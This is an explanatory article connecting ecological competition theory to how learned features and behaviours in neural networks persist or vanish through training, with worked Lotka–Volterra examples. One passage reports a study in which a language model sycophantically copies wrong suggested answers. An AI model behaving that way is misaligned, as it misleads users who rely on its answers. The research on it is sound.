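# Competition among learned features in neural networks, and which behaviours survive

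## What does it mean for learned features to compete?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the program until its outputs fit the examples. The network comes to represent many properties of its inputs, called features, such as an edge in an image or the language of a sentence. It has limited room for them, and two features compete when strengthening one weakens the other. Plants compete for light in the same sense, without intending to. Ecologists have a theory of when such competitors can coexist and when one drives out the other. Does that theory also predict which features, and which of the behaviours that depend on them, survive further training?

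### Weights, activations and training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a network as layers of simple units, called neurons because they are loosely modelled on brain cells, joined by connections whose varying strengths are called weights. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) defines a layer as a function that takes a list of numbers x and returns σ(Wx + b), where W and b hold the weights and σ is a fixed function that acts on each number separately. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights are fixed after training, but a layer's outputs, called its activations, change with every input. A layer of 512 neurons outputs 512 numbers, which one can picture as a single point in 512-dimensional space.

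Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this over and over. Many training runs also include weight decay, a constant pull of all weights towards zero. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a theoretical study of what networks fail to learn, writes weight decay as a penalty on top of the loss: half of λ times the sum of the squared weights. One step of training then replaces a weight w with

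w − η(∂L/∂w + λw)

where L is the loss without the penalty, η the size of the step and λ the strength of the pull. Suppose the loss no longer depends on some weight. The term ∂L/∂w is then zero and only the pull remains. With ηλ = 0.001, that weight shrinks to about 37% of its size in a thousand steps. So under weight decay, whatever has stopped reducing the error slowly fades.

### Features as directions

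Researchers have not settled on what counts as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and leaned towards one, roughly a property of the input that a large enough network would give its own neuron. They were more confident about how networks store features, which they described as directions in the space of activations. In their account, the more strongly a feature is present in the input, the further the activation lies along that feature's direction, and when several features are present, their contributions add up. A later layer can read a feature by measuring how far the activation reaches along its direction.

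In two dimensions, two features can have directions at right angles, so neither affects the reading of the other. A third feature's direction cannot be at right angles to both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through the most even arrangement, in which the three directions are 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When each feature that is present has the value 1, the readings are as follows.

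| Features present | Activation | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, a ReLU sets the two spurious negative readings to zero, so the result is exact. When two are present, each reads at half its true value. When all three are present, the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases.

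In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, the error that one feature introduces into the reading of another. Interference can make a reading too high or too low. In Levine's example of five features spread evenly around a plane, when two neighbours are present at once, the first reads 1.31 instead of 1.

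This happens on a large scale in real networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives two examples. The image classifier ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B selects among more than 128,000 words and word fragments using 4,096 dimensions. This is possible partly because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, and partly because most features are absent most of the time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of text about the Eiffel Tower, which seldom activates features related to quantum physics. Those features can therefore share dimensions with little interference.

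Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which can be mistaken for superposition. According to the research note *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. But neurons can respond to several things even when features aren't short of room. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features at right angles are rotated 45° relative to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, yet the features don't interfere with each other.

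### Features and behaviours

From here on, a behaviour is a regular way that a network's output responds to some class of inputs, produced by one or more features inside the network. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists refusal, along with truthfulness and sentiment, among the concepts for which language models have a direction that researchers can both read and manipulate. For refusal, the feature is that direction, and the behaviour is turning down a request such as one for help with a crime.

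Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, draw nearly the same distinction, between traits at the level of outputs and traits at the level of activations, for a practical reason. They gave a language model multiple-choice arithmetic questions along with a suggested answer, which was often wrong. A reply that copies a wrong suggestion is sycophantic whichever version of the model produced it. But the direction that represents a feature in the activations may rotate during training, so that a measurement that found the feature earlier misses it later.

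Finding a feature also does not establish that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. Near the bottom, some decoder can recover the feature's value from the activations. Near the top, a researcher has changed the feature and observed the behaviour change along the claimed path. The difference matters for survival because tests that look only at outputs cannot show whether a behaviour that has disappeared is extinct or dormant. It is extinct if the machinery that produced it is gone, and dormant if that machinery remains but is not expressed.

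### What happens to a network after its first training

Language models get most of their abilities in pre-training, a long first stage of training on a huge and varied body of text. Developers then keep changing them through continued training, which is any further training of a trained network, whether by imitation or by reward.

In supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to imitate a smaller, curated set of example responses. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as mostly bringing out and formatting abilities the model already has. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own outputs, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. It therefore can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears in those outputs. In a small simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that no available output displayed could neither rise nor fall, however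 well it would have matched the reward.

Pruning removes weights from a network, usually by scoring each weight for importance, deleting the lowest-ranking ones and checking whether the network still performs well enough. Distillation leaves the original network, the teacher, unchanged and trains another, usually smaller network, the student, on the teacher's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions cases where as few as 1,000 such outputs were enough to fine-tune a highly capable model.

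Pruning, reinforcement learning and distillation put pressure on different parts of the network. Pruning directly reduces the network's capacity. Reinforcement learning acts through the outputs and changes the network's internals only as far as the outputs require. In distillation, the student is trained on the teacher's outputs but not its activations, so a behaviour that is dormant in the teacher cannot transfer directly. A theory of which behaviours persist therefore has to specify what they were competing for.

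### Three things to compete for

Learned features can compete for at least three things that can be limited in a network: dimensions in the activations, credit for reducing the training error, and probability of being expressed in the output. In the earlier example of an arithmetic question with a suggested answer, a network could represent both the answer it works out and the one the user suggests, and it could base its reply on either.

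Dimensions are the scarce resource in the 120° picture. If the direction for the suggested answer overlaps with the direction for the calculated one, each interferes with reading the other. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself, between 0 and 1. The capacities of all features together cannot exceed the number of dimensions. In the 120° picture, each of the three features has two thirds of a dimension, which uses up both dimensions. A fourth feature would lower the average to at most a half. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) explicitly describes features as competing for the same directions, and concludes that changing one disturbs the others.

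Overlap between features may also be useful. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models align related features because doing so is efficient, since the alignment encodes how the features are related and lets them share information. The evidence covers a fairly small set of features for which human ratings exist, but it is a reason not to infer the strength of competition from the angles between features alone.

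Features can also compete for credit for reducing the error, even when the network has room for all of them. A network learns a feature because it reduces the error, so once the error is gone, there is nothing left to learn from. For a yes-or-no task with the standard loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the network favours the right answer, the gradient from one example with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m). This is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.018 at m = 4. A feature that raises the margin from 0 to 4 on its own therefore cuts the gradient available to every other feature on that example to about a twenty-eighth.

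*Gradient Starvation* demonstrates the effect with points in a plane that belong to two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate was sufficient, the network learned only that one. Longer training, weight decay and a different architecture did not make it use the vertical coordinate too. The network had 500 hidden neurons for two coordinates, so a shortage of dimensions is very unlikely to be the cause. In the arithmetic case, if the suggestion is right nine times out of ten, a network that learns early to copy it has only the remaining tenth of the examples to push it towards doing the sum.

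Replies also compete for probability, because the chances of all possible replies to a question add up to 100%. If training raises the chance that the network gives the calculated answer from 50% to 80%, the combined chance of all other replies falls from 50% to 20%, whether or not the features behind them have changed. *Lotka-Volterra competition mechanism embedded in a decision-making method* (2019) shows that this constraint alone can produce ecological dynamics. In its method for finding the most rewarding of several options, the probabilities of choosing each option follow the equations that ecologists use for competing species, and one option ends up crowding out the rest.

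A behaviour can lose one of these contests but not the others. What follows is an inference from the mechanics, and none of the works above tested it as a whole. A behaviour that loses only probability should go dormant, and a small change might bring it back. A behaviour whose features lose their dimensions should go extinct. Loss of credit falls between the two. The machinery stays for a time, but nothing maintains it, and weight decay or interference from newer features can wear it away. If this is right, a result about one kind of competition would not be evidence about another.

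### From species to behaviours

Ecologists hold that competitors coexist when each limits its own growth more than it limits the growth of the others. To apply this to networks, one would treat a feature's strength as the size of a population, measure how much features or behaviours limit each other, and predict, before any further training, which of them will last. Such a prediction would help a developer who wants to remove an undesired behaviour and keep the useful ones.

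Research on competition among features has developed along largely separate lines, which differ on what the competing unit is. In research on superposition, the units are directions. Soubki and colleagues treat each pair of prompt and reply as a member of a population, and arrive at an equation from evolutionary biology. *Pruning as Evolution* (2026) treats groups of weights as populations. Redundant groups compete for influence, and some decay even though they still contribute something. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from patterns of thought, which training favours or disfavours through the actions they lead to. A result about one of these units may not hold for another.

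Few studies have tested competition between features directly. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, followed rival representations inside small networks that learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and found that only a few survived. Linear equations described this well, although the ecological equations that inspired them are nonlinear because they multiply the sizes of competing populations together. Dipu, Shamil and Chowdhury (2026), in *Neural Succession*, applied the ecological equations to features and found that they predicted poorly what a network forgets, while a measure of compatibility between whole tasks did much better. Neither study measured behaviours, which are usually larger than a single feature and smaller than a task.

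## When do competing species coexist?

The ecological equations behind both studies date from the 1920s, when the mathematician Vito Volterra modelled two species living on the same limited food. His equations predicted that if either species has any advantage, it eventually drives out the other. The Soviet biologist Gause tested this with *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria, and described the experiments in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934).

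Gause put 20 individuals each of *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* into tubes holding 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution. Every day for 25 days he spun the tubes in a centrifuge, removed the old liquid and added a fresh, equal dose of a single kind of bacterium. He wanted each tube to contain only one niche, or way of making a living, because in nature one competitor may have the advantage in some places and its rival in others. Each species levelled off at a steady population when grown alone. Macmillan's *Competition for a limiting resource* reports that when the two were grown together, *P. aurelia* continued to grow well and *P. caudatum* declined to extinction. *P. caudatum* survived when grown with *P. bursaria* instead. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence* explains that *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast cells, while the other two species fed mainly on floating bacteria.

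The loss of *P. caudatum* is an example of what ecologists call competitive exclusion, in which one competitor disappears because another uses the same resources better. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, stated the general rule as "Complete competitors cannot coexist" and explained it with an imaginary bank. The bank pays one of its two depositors 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, it takes away one million, in proportion to what each holds. This doesn't change the ratio between the accounts, but the difference in interest shifts it by about one part in ten thousand a year. If the deposits start equal, the favoured customer has a hundred times as much as the other after about 47,000 years, and eventually has everything.

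Hardin also argued that no experiment could refute the principle on its own. If one species dies out, the ecologist counts that as confirmation. If both survive, the ecologist looks for some difference between them, and no two species are exactly alike. Hardin found this acceptable, since scientists test whole models and not isolated laws. Simha (2022) is more critical, because the principle leads ecologists to look for a difference to explain every case of coexistence. A theory avoids this circularity if researchers can predict the outcome in advance from measurements of the competitors.

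### The invasion test

The Lotka–Volterra equations say what to measure. For two species with population sizes N1 and N2, they are

dN1/dt = N1(r1 − a11N1 − a12N2)

dN2/dt = N2(r2 − a21N1 − a22N2)

or, for any number of species, dN_i/dt = N_i(r_i − Σ_j a_ij N_j). The left-hand side is the speed at which a population changes. The growth rate r applies when there is almost no competition. Each coefficient a measures how much one more individual slows growth: a11 is the effect of species 1 on itself, and a12 is the effect of species 2 on species 1. If the equations carry over to training, a feature's strength θ takes the place of N.

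Suppose species 2 has the habitat to itself. It grows until r2 − a22N2 = 0, so its population settles at r2/a22. Now add a few individuals of species 1, too few to affect anyone's growth. Their population grows at the rate

r1 − a12·r2/a22

This is the invasion growth rate of species 1. The newcomers multiply if it is positive and die out if it is negative. With the roles swapped, the invasion growth rate of species 2 is r2 − a21·r1/a11. When both rates are positive, each species recovers whenever it becomes rare, so they coexist. The ecologist Peter Chesson, who developed much of modern coexistence theory, builds on this test. In his version (Chesson 2013, in *Species Competition and Predation*), to coexist, each species must limit its own growth more than it limits the other's.

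Requiring both rates to be positive gives

a12/a22 < r1/r2 < a11/a21

Multiplying all three parts by √(a21·a22/(a12·a11)) makes the two ends mirror images of each other:

ρ < (r1/r2)·√(a21·a22/(a12·a11)) < 1/ρ, where ρ = √(a12·a21/(a11·a22))

Here ρ is niche overlap, which measures how strongly the species limit each other relative to how strongly they limit themselves. The middle expression is the fitness ratio, their relative competitive ability apart from niche overlap. Chesson writes r outside the brackets in the growth equations, which moves r1/r2 into the coefficients, but the condition is the same.

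If neither species affects the other, ρ is zero and they can coexist at any fitness ratio. At ρ = 0.5, a species needs more than twice the other's fitness to exclude it. At ρ = 1, no range of fitness ratios allows coexistence, and even Hardin's difference of a hundredth of a percentage point leads to exclusion. The table gives four worked cases in which r2, a11 and a22 all equal 1.

| Outcome | r1 | a12 and a21 | ρ | Fitness ratio | Invasion rate, species 1 | Invasion rate, species 2 |
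|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Species 1 excludes species 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.20 | −0.08 |
| Species 1 excludes species 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| First arrival wins | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.30 | −0.80 |

In the coexistence case, the fitness ratio of 1.2 lies between 0.6 and 1.67, and the populations settle at 0.94 and 0.44. Raising r1 to 1.8 pushes the ratio above 1.67, and species 2 dies out. Species 2 also dies out if r1 stays at 1.2 but the species interfere more with each other, because at an overlap of 0.9 they can coexist only at ratios up to 1.11.

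Exclusion can be so slow that anyone who stopped watching early would count the losing species as a survivor. A rare population with a growth rate of −0.08 per unit of time still has 45% of its original numbers after ten units, and takes about 58 to fall to 1%. Chesson adds that when the coefficients summarize competition for food or other resources, the equations predict the populations' long-term outcome but not their short-term changes.

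Gause had already measured such coefficients in two yeasts, *Saccharomyces* and *Schizosaccharomyces*, which stop growing once enough alcohol builds up. In 1932, with almost no air, a unit of *Schizosaccharomyces* held back *Saccharomyces* 3.05 times as much as a unit of *Saccharomyces* did. In the other direction, the figure was 0.40. With more air, the figures were 1.25 and 0.85. Chesson's later formulas give a niche overlap, ρ, of 1.10 with almost no air and 1.03 with more. Values near one make sense because, if alcohol alone limited both yeasts, the two figures would be reciprocals, like 1.25 and 0.80, and ρ would be exactly one.

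The fitness ratio of *Saccharomyces* to *Schizosaccharomyces* is 0.75 without air and 1.17 with it. *Schizosaccharomyces* should therefore win without air, even though it grows only a fifth as fast as its rival, while *Saccharomyces* should win with air. Gause couldn't observe this in his tubes because the alcohol stopped all growth before either yeast could displace the other.

### When the first arrival wins

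In the last row of the table, each species harms the other more than it harms itself. Both invasion growth rates are negative, so whichever species is established keeps the other out. Ecologists call this a priority effect. It occurs when ρ is greater than one and the fitness ratio lies between 1/ρ and ρ. The equations have a balance point, with populations of 0.24 and 0.64, but after almost any disturbance the populations move away from it until only one species is left.

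This might explain a result that puzzled Hardin. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions it was not always the same one, however carefully they controlled the environment. If ρ was above one, small chance differences early on could have determined which species survived.

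When ρ exceeds one, making competitors more equal does not help them coexist. If one species is much stronger, it wins regardless of which arrives first, but if the two are closely matched, the winner depends on which arrives first. Grainger (2019) found that higher sugar concentrations made these priority effects more likely by reducing the fitness differences between competing species.

### What helps competitors coexist

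A stabilizing mechanism lowers niche overlap, so that each competitor limits itself more than it limits the other. The yeast diet of *P. bursaria* is an example, because it means the competing species need different food. Specialized predators can have the same effect, because a predator that feeds mainly on one species becomes more numerous when that species is common, and then limits its growth.

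An equalizing mechanism brings the fitness ratio closer to one. It is often a trade-off, as when a plant that puts more resources into defence survives better but grows more slowly, which keeps it from outperforming its neighbours in every respect. Equalizing mechanisms can't produce stable coexistence on their own. If two species have equal fitness and ρ = 1, their shares of the habitat drift with chance births and deaths, and a species that becomes rare has no advantage that would help it recover.

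Chesson explains that coexistence depends on how strongly species compete with each other relative to how strongly each competes with itself. Thinning out both populations need not change this balance, and it can even eliminate one of the species. In the coexistence case above, suppose that some outside cause lowers both growth rates by 0.75, from 1.2 and 1 to 0.45 and 0.25. The fitness ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.8, and species 2 disappears. Weight decay would be a loss of this kind, since it removes the same fraction of every weight at each step.

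If a predator eats both species indiscriminately and multiplies as they do, extra prey of either species means more predators for both, which adds the same amount to all four coefficients. Adding 2 to each raises niche overlap in the coexistence case from 0.6 to 0.87 and lowers the upper limit to 1.15, so species 2 is again lost. A predator that prefers the stronger competitor can bring the fitness ratio back towards one, provided it doesn't eat so many that it reverses the ranking.

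Niche overlap may matter more in practice than fitness differences. The title of Buche (2022), *Niche differences not fitness differences explain predicted coexistence*, indicates that niche differences accounted for which species the theory expected to coexist.

### Coexistence through a changing environment

Chesson's theory started from a less obvious stabilizing mechanism, the storage effect, in which competitors coexist because the environment keeps changing. For example, two species of fish might share a reef with 100 territories. Each year, 10% of the adults die, and the young of each species win the vacant territories in proportion to their numbers. In warm years, each adult of species A has ten young and each adult of species B has one. In cool years, each adult of species A has one and each adult of species B has ten.

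Suppose A holds nearly all the territories. In a warm year, its 1,000 young compete for ten places, so a B adult's single offspring has a 1% chance of getting one. Since 90% of B's adults survive, its population is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91. In a cool year, A has only 100 young, and each of a B adult's ten offspring has a 10% chance. B's population is then multiplied by 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. Over the two years, it grows by a factor of 1.73. By symmetry, A would also recover if it were rare.

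If all the adults instead die every year, B's population is multiplied by 0.1 in the warm year and by 10 in the cool one, so it returns to its original size. The changing climate alone gives a rare species no advantage. The species also needs some way to carry the gains of good years through bad ones, such as long-lived adults or, in plants, dormant seeds in the soil.

Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, express the same idea in a formula for a species' average growth rate:

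average growth ≈ average E + average C + γ·cov(E, C)

E is the effect of the environment on the species' growth, and C is the effect of other organisms, which is negative when they compete. The covariance, cov(E, C), measures whether the two rise and fall together. When a common species has a good year, its own young crowd the habitat, so a high E comes with a low C and the covariance is negative. A rare species has its good years when the common one is doing badly, so it avoids most of this crowding. The factor γ measures how much the effect of the environment depends on competition. In the reef example it is positive, because surviving adults limit the losses in bad years, while a good year with few competitors brings large gains. The last term therefore lowers the growth of whichever species is common.

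The storage effect is easier to invoke than to measure. Barabás and colleagues noted that ecologists had cited one article, which proposed a version based on differences between places, more than 350 times. They knew of only one published study that had used the article's methods to measure the effect in the field.

### Can the two mechanisms be separated?

Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019) argue in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms* that one can hardly ever promote coexistence by lowering the overlap or evening out the fitness in this inequality without changing the other quantity too. They studied models that represent resource consumption explicitly instead of summarising its effects in competition coefficients, and found that a change in consumption usually alters both quantities. Whether a change in one raises or lowers the other depends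 on the details of the model.

Niche overlap and the fitness ratio depend on the same four coefficients, so changing one coefficient changes both. In the coexistence case, halving a12, the harm that species 2 does to species 1, leaves species 2's invasion growth rate at 0.28, because a12 doesn't appear in it. The same change lowers niche overlap from 0.6 to 0.42, which looks like stabilization, but moves the fitness ratio further from one, from 1.2 to 1.7, which looks like a threat to species 2. Anyone who read the change in the fitness ratio as a cause acting on its own would wrongly conclude that species 2 was at greater risk.

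The inequality still holds, because it is the invasion test rearranged. Song and colleagues suggest treating stabilization and equalization as summaries of the combined effect of many processes, rather than as causes. Barabás and colleagues likewise consider the concepts useful when applied with care, but often oversimplified. Chesson warns that both niche overlap and fitness can change with circumstances, since a different resident species may leave different resources for an invader. It is therefore safest to use the theory to predict an outcome from measured coefficients. To predict the effect of an intervention, one has to know how it changes the coefficients.

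### Many species

With more than two species, the invasion test is not enough. Song and colleagues describe two ways it can fail. Species may coexist stably even though some of them could not return after being lost. It is also possible for every species to be able to invade the others, but for a successful invasion to cause further extinctions. No simple combination of pairwise tests seems to cover these cases. *The Effect of Intra- and Interspecific Competition on Coexistence in Multispecies Communities* (2016) extends the two-species rule to communities in which the members of each pair affect each other equally. The extended rule depends on how interaction strengths vary across the community and on how the community is structured.

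Coexistence depends on two separate conditions. A set of species is feasible if it has an equilibrium where every species has a positive population. The equilibrium is stable if the populations return to it after a disturbance. In *Robust coexistence in competitive ecological communities* (2026), Lechón-Alonso, Kundu and colleagues studied both conditions in large communities with random interactions, gradually increasing how strongly each species limits itself.

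In an example with six species, when self-limitation is weak, some species die out, and which ones survive depends on the starting numbers, as in a priority effect. At an intermediate level, one species dies out whatever the starting numbers, and the other five settle at a stable equilibrium. When self-limitation is strong, all six coexist. Lechón-Alonso and colleagues proved that as self-limitation increases in large competitive communities of this kind, they almost always become stable before they become feasible. A large community that can coexist therefore almost certainly does so stably, and in one that can't, species die out until the rest reach a stable equilibrium.

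It is much harder for all the species to coexist than for only some of them to. Lechón-Alonso and colleagues give a formula for the probability that all of them can, which is roughly the chance that one species has a positive population, raised to the power of the number of species. In the simplest case, where the effects of different species are uncorrelated, self-limitation is best measured by dividing it by the product of the spread of those effects and the square root of the number of competitors. At a level of 2 on this scale, 100 species have about a 1% chance of all coexisting. At a level of 3, the chance is 79% for 100 species but only about 10% for 1,000. These figures assume random interactions, but a network's features may not interact randomly, since related ones tend to align.

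### Forecasting extinction in living populations

Ecologists have applied the theory to real species dozens of times, but have rarely followed populations long enough to see whether its predictions came true. Part of the difficulty is that competition depends on conditions. *Temperature dependent competitive outcomes* describes two fruit flies, *Drosophila santomea* and *D. yakuba*, whose fitness varies with temperature in much the same way when each is raised alone. In competition, *D. santomea* does better at 18°C and *D. yakuba* at 25°C, a reversal that measuring each species alone would not have revealed.

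In *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, Terry (2025) tested the theory directly on 240 small populations of a highland fruit fly, *D. pallidifrons*. Each began with three females and two males at 24°C. The temperature then rose by 0.4°C per generation for ten generations, and half the populations also experienced random swings of 1.5°C. Terry also added a few *D. pandora*, a lowland species that tolerates heat better, to half the populations in the second, fourth and eighth generations. Terry counted every fly, more than 58,000 in all.

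The Lotka–Volterra equations fitted these counts poorly, partly because they often predicted negative numbers of flies. Terry instead used a related model in which crowding divides a population's growth instead of subtracting from it, and which has its own versions of ρ and the fitness ratio. As the temperature rose, the model predicted first that *D. pallidifrons* would exclude *D. pandora*, then that both could persist, and finally that *D. pandora* would exclude *D. pallidifrons*. Terry compared the predicted generation of extinction with the observed one and with the result of a direct simulation of the same populations that didn't use coexistence theory.

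| Conditions | Observed mean generation of extinction | Coexistence theory | Direct simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady warming, competitor | 6.07 | 8.04 | 6.29 |
| Variable warming, competitor | 5.77 | 6.57 | 5.69 |
| Steady warming, alone | 7.55 | – | 6.31 |
| Variable warming, alone | 5.62 | – | 5.73 |

Under steady warming, the theory predicted extinction two generations too late, an error of 0.8°C. Its central 66% range ran from about generation 6 to generation 9, most of the second half of the experiment. The simulation was closer on average but missed the effect of the competitor, which brought extinction forward by a generation and a half in the experiment under steady warming. Unlike the simulation, the theory correctly predicted that competition and temperature swings together would do less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

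The test was somewhat lenient, because Terry used the same flies to fit the model and to check it. When Terry refitted the *D. pallidifrons* model without the populations used for the main comparison, the predicted threshold moved from 26.7°C to 27.4°C, further from the observed result. The invasion test also assumes populations so large that luck averages out, but these populations averaged about 20 females, and tubes kept under identical conditions often had very different outcomes by chance. It also assumes that rarity itself is never a handicap, but in earlier experiments with these species, solitary mated females laid fewer eggs.

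Terry thinks this accuracy is close to the best we could expect, because wild populations face more competitors, more enemies and less predictable weather. Even in the laboratory, the average extinction happened at a temperature where the theory predicted that coexistence was the most likely outcome.

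## When does training a network obey the equations of competing species?

The Lotka–Volterra equations exactly describe the training of one very simple neural network, though they fitted Terry's fruit flies poorly. *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Berthier, 2022) studies this network, which performs linear regression. It multiplies each input feature by a number and adds the results to make a prediction. Suppose it predicts the price of a house from the floor area and the number of rooms. Both features rise with the price and with each other, because larger houses tend to have more rooms. Once the network has predicted part of the price from the area, it no longer needs to predict that part from the rooms.

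### A network that follows the equations exactly

In ordinary linear regression, training adjusts each feature's strength θ directly. In a diagonal linear network, each feature passes through two layers with one weight in each, and its strength depends on the product of the two weights. Berthier used a version in which both weights equal u, and set θ = u²/4. This network can make the same predictions as ordinary regression, as long as no strength has to be negative, but it learns differently because training adjusts u rather than θ.

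Training lowers the squared error

f = ½ Σ_k (y_k − Σ_j θ_j x_kj)²

where y_k is the price of house k and x_kj is the value of feature j for that house. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so each weight changes at the speed du_i/dt = −∂f/∂u_i. A small change in u_i changes θ_i by u_i/2 times as much. This factor enters twice, first in the effect of the error on the weight and then in the effect of the weight on the strength:

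dθ_i/dt = −(u_i/2)·(u_i/2)·∂f/∂θ_i = −θ_i·∂f/∂θ_i

Working out the derivative gives

dθ_i/dt = θ_i(r_i − Σ_j M_ij θ_j)

As Berthier points out, this is the Lotka–Volterra system, with strengths in place of populations. The growth rate r_i = Σ_k x_ki y_k measures how useful feature i is, meaning how closely it follows the answers across the training examples. The competition coefficient M_ij = Σ_k x_ki x_kj measures how closely features i and j follow each other.

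The expression in brackets is also the match between feature i and the error left after every feature has contributed. The features in this network therefore compete for credit rather than for dimensions, since each has its own weights.

The factor θ_i in front of the brackets makes a feature in the diagonal network grow like a population, in proportion to the strength it already has. A feature that starts at exactly zero therefore stays there, whereas in ordinary regression, which lacks this factor, it can start growing at once. The factor comes from the second layer, because the error signal that updates a weight in one layer is multiplied by the matching weight in the other.

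### When two features coexist

Berthier does not discuss coexistence, but the invasion test applies directly to this equation. Scale two features so that M11 = M22 = 1, and let c be their overlap, M12, which is greater than zero. Alone, each feature settles at a strength equal to its r, so the invasion growth rates are r1 − c·r2 and r2 − c·r1. Both are positive exactly when

c < r1/r2 < 1/c

This is Chesson's inequality, with c as the niche overlap ρ and r1/r2 as the fitness ratio. For features of any scale, ρ is M12/√(M11·M22), which is the correlation between the two features if both average zero. The fitness ratio is then the ratio of their correlations with the answers. So a feature can invade if it still helps to predict the answers after the network has made the best use of its competitor.

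With c = 0.6, r1 = 1 and r2 = 0.8, the ratio r1/r2 is 1.25, which lies between 0.6 and 1.67, so both features survive. Their strengths settle at (1 − 0.48)/0.64 = 0.8125 and (0.8 − 0.6)/0.64 = 0.3125. If r2 is 0.5 instead, the ratio is 2 and the invasion growth rate of feature 2 is −0.1, so feature 2 dies out and feature 1 settles at 1.

The losing feature is still useful, because on its own it would settle at a strength of 0.5. In the housing example, the number of rooms would predict the price only because larger houses have more rooms. Among houses with the same floor area, those with more rooms would be slightly cheaper.

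Exclusion is as slow here as among species, and it is never quite complete. At a rate of −0.1, the losing feature shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 in 100 units of time. If the training data then changed so that r2 rose to 0.8, the feature would grow at a rate of 0.2 and return to its original size after 50 units. In this model, a feature that loses the competition can recover when conditions improve, but recovery takes longer after a longer decline.

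### How weight decay removes the weaker feature

Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, added weight decay to the same kind of network. Suppose the penalty is λ/4 times the sum of the squared weights, which equals λ times the sum of the strengths. (In the notation used earlier for weight decay, this is a pull of strength λ/2.) The equation becomes

dθ_i/dt = θ_i(r_i − λ − Σ_j M_ij θ_j)

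Weight decay thus subtracts the same amount from the usefulness of every feature. This hurts the weaker feature more, just as an equal loss of growth eliminated one of two coexisting species in the ecological example. With c = 0.6, r1 = 1 and r2 = 0.8, feature 2 survives only if 0.8 − λ is greater than 0.6(1 − λ), so any λ above 0.5 removes it. The strengths below are calculated from the equation.

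| Weight decay λ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 2 without a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8125 | 0.3125 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

When weight decay is between 0.5 and 0.8, feature 2 disappears only because feature 1 is present. In general, the weaker feature, feature 2, disappears once weight decay exceeds (r2 − c·r1)/(1 − c). If the two features are equally useful, both disappear when weight decay reaches their usefulness, however much they overlap. If one is more useful, greater overlap lowers the threshold for the other.

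### Which features appear first, and which disappear again

Networks often start training with very small feature strengths. Suppose both features in the coexistence example start at 0.00000001. Feature 1 grows at a rate of 1 and approaches full strength after about 18 units of time. By then feature 2, growing at 0.8, has reached only 0.025. Feature 1 has removed most of the error, which cuts the growth rate of feature 2 to 0.2. Feature 2 therefore needs about another 18 units and becomes established at about 37, compared with 23 without a competitor.

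The error would show a long plateau, a sudden drop, a second plateau and a second drop. Berthier's 2022 paper proves that learning follows this stepwise pattern when the starting strengths are tiny, and it gives the time of each step. The proof assumes that every M_ij between different features is zero or negative, which means that the features help each other. Under that assumption no strength ever falls, so the theorem doesn't cover competition. The paper also shows that the order in which features arrive doesn't reliably indicate their importance. In its simulation with four features, the last to arrive ended up as the second strongest and produced the largest drop in error.

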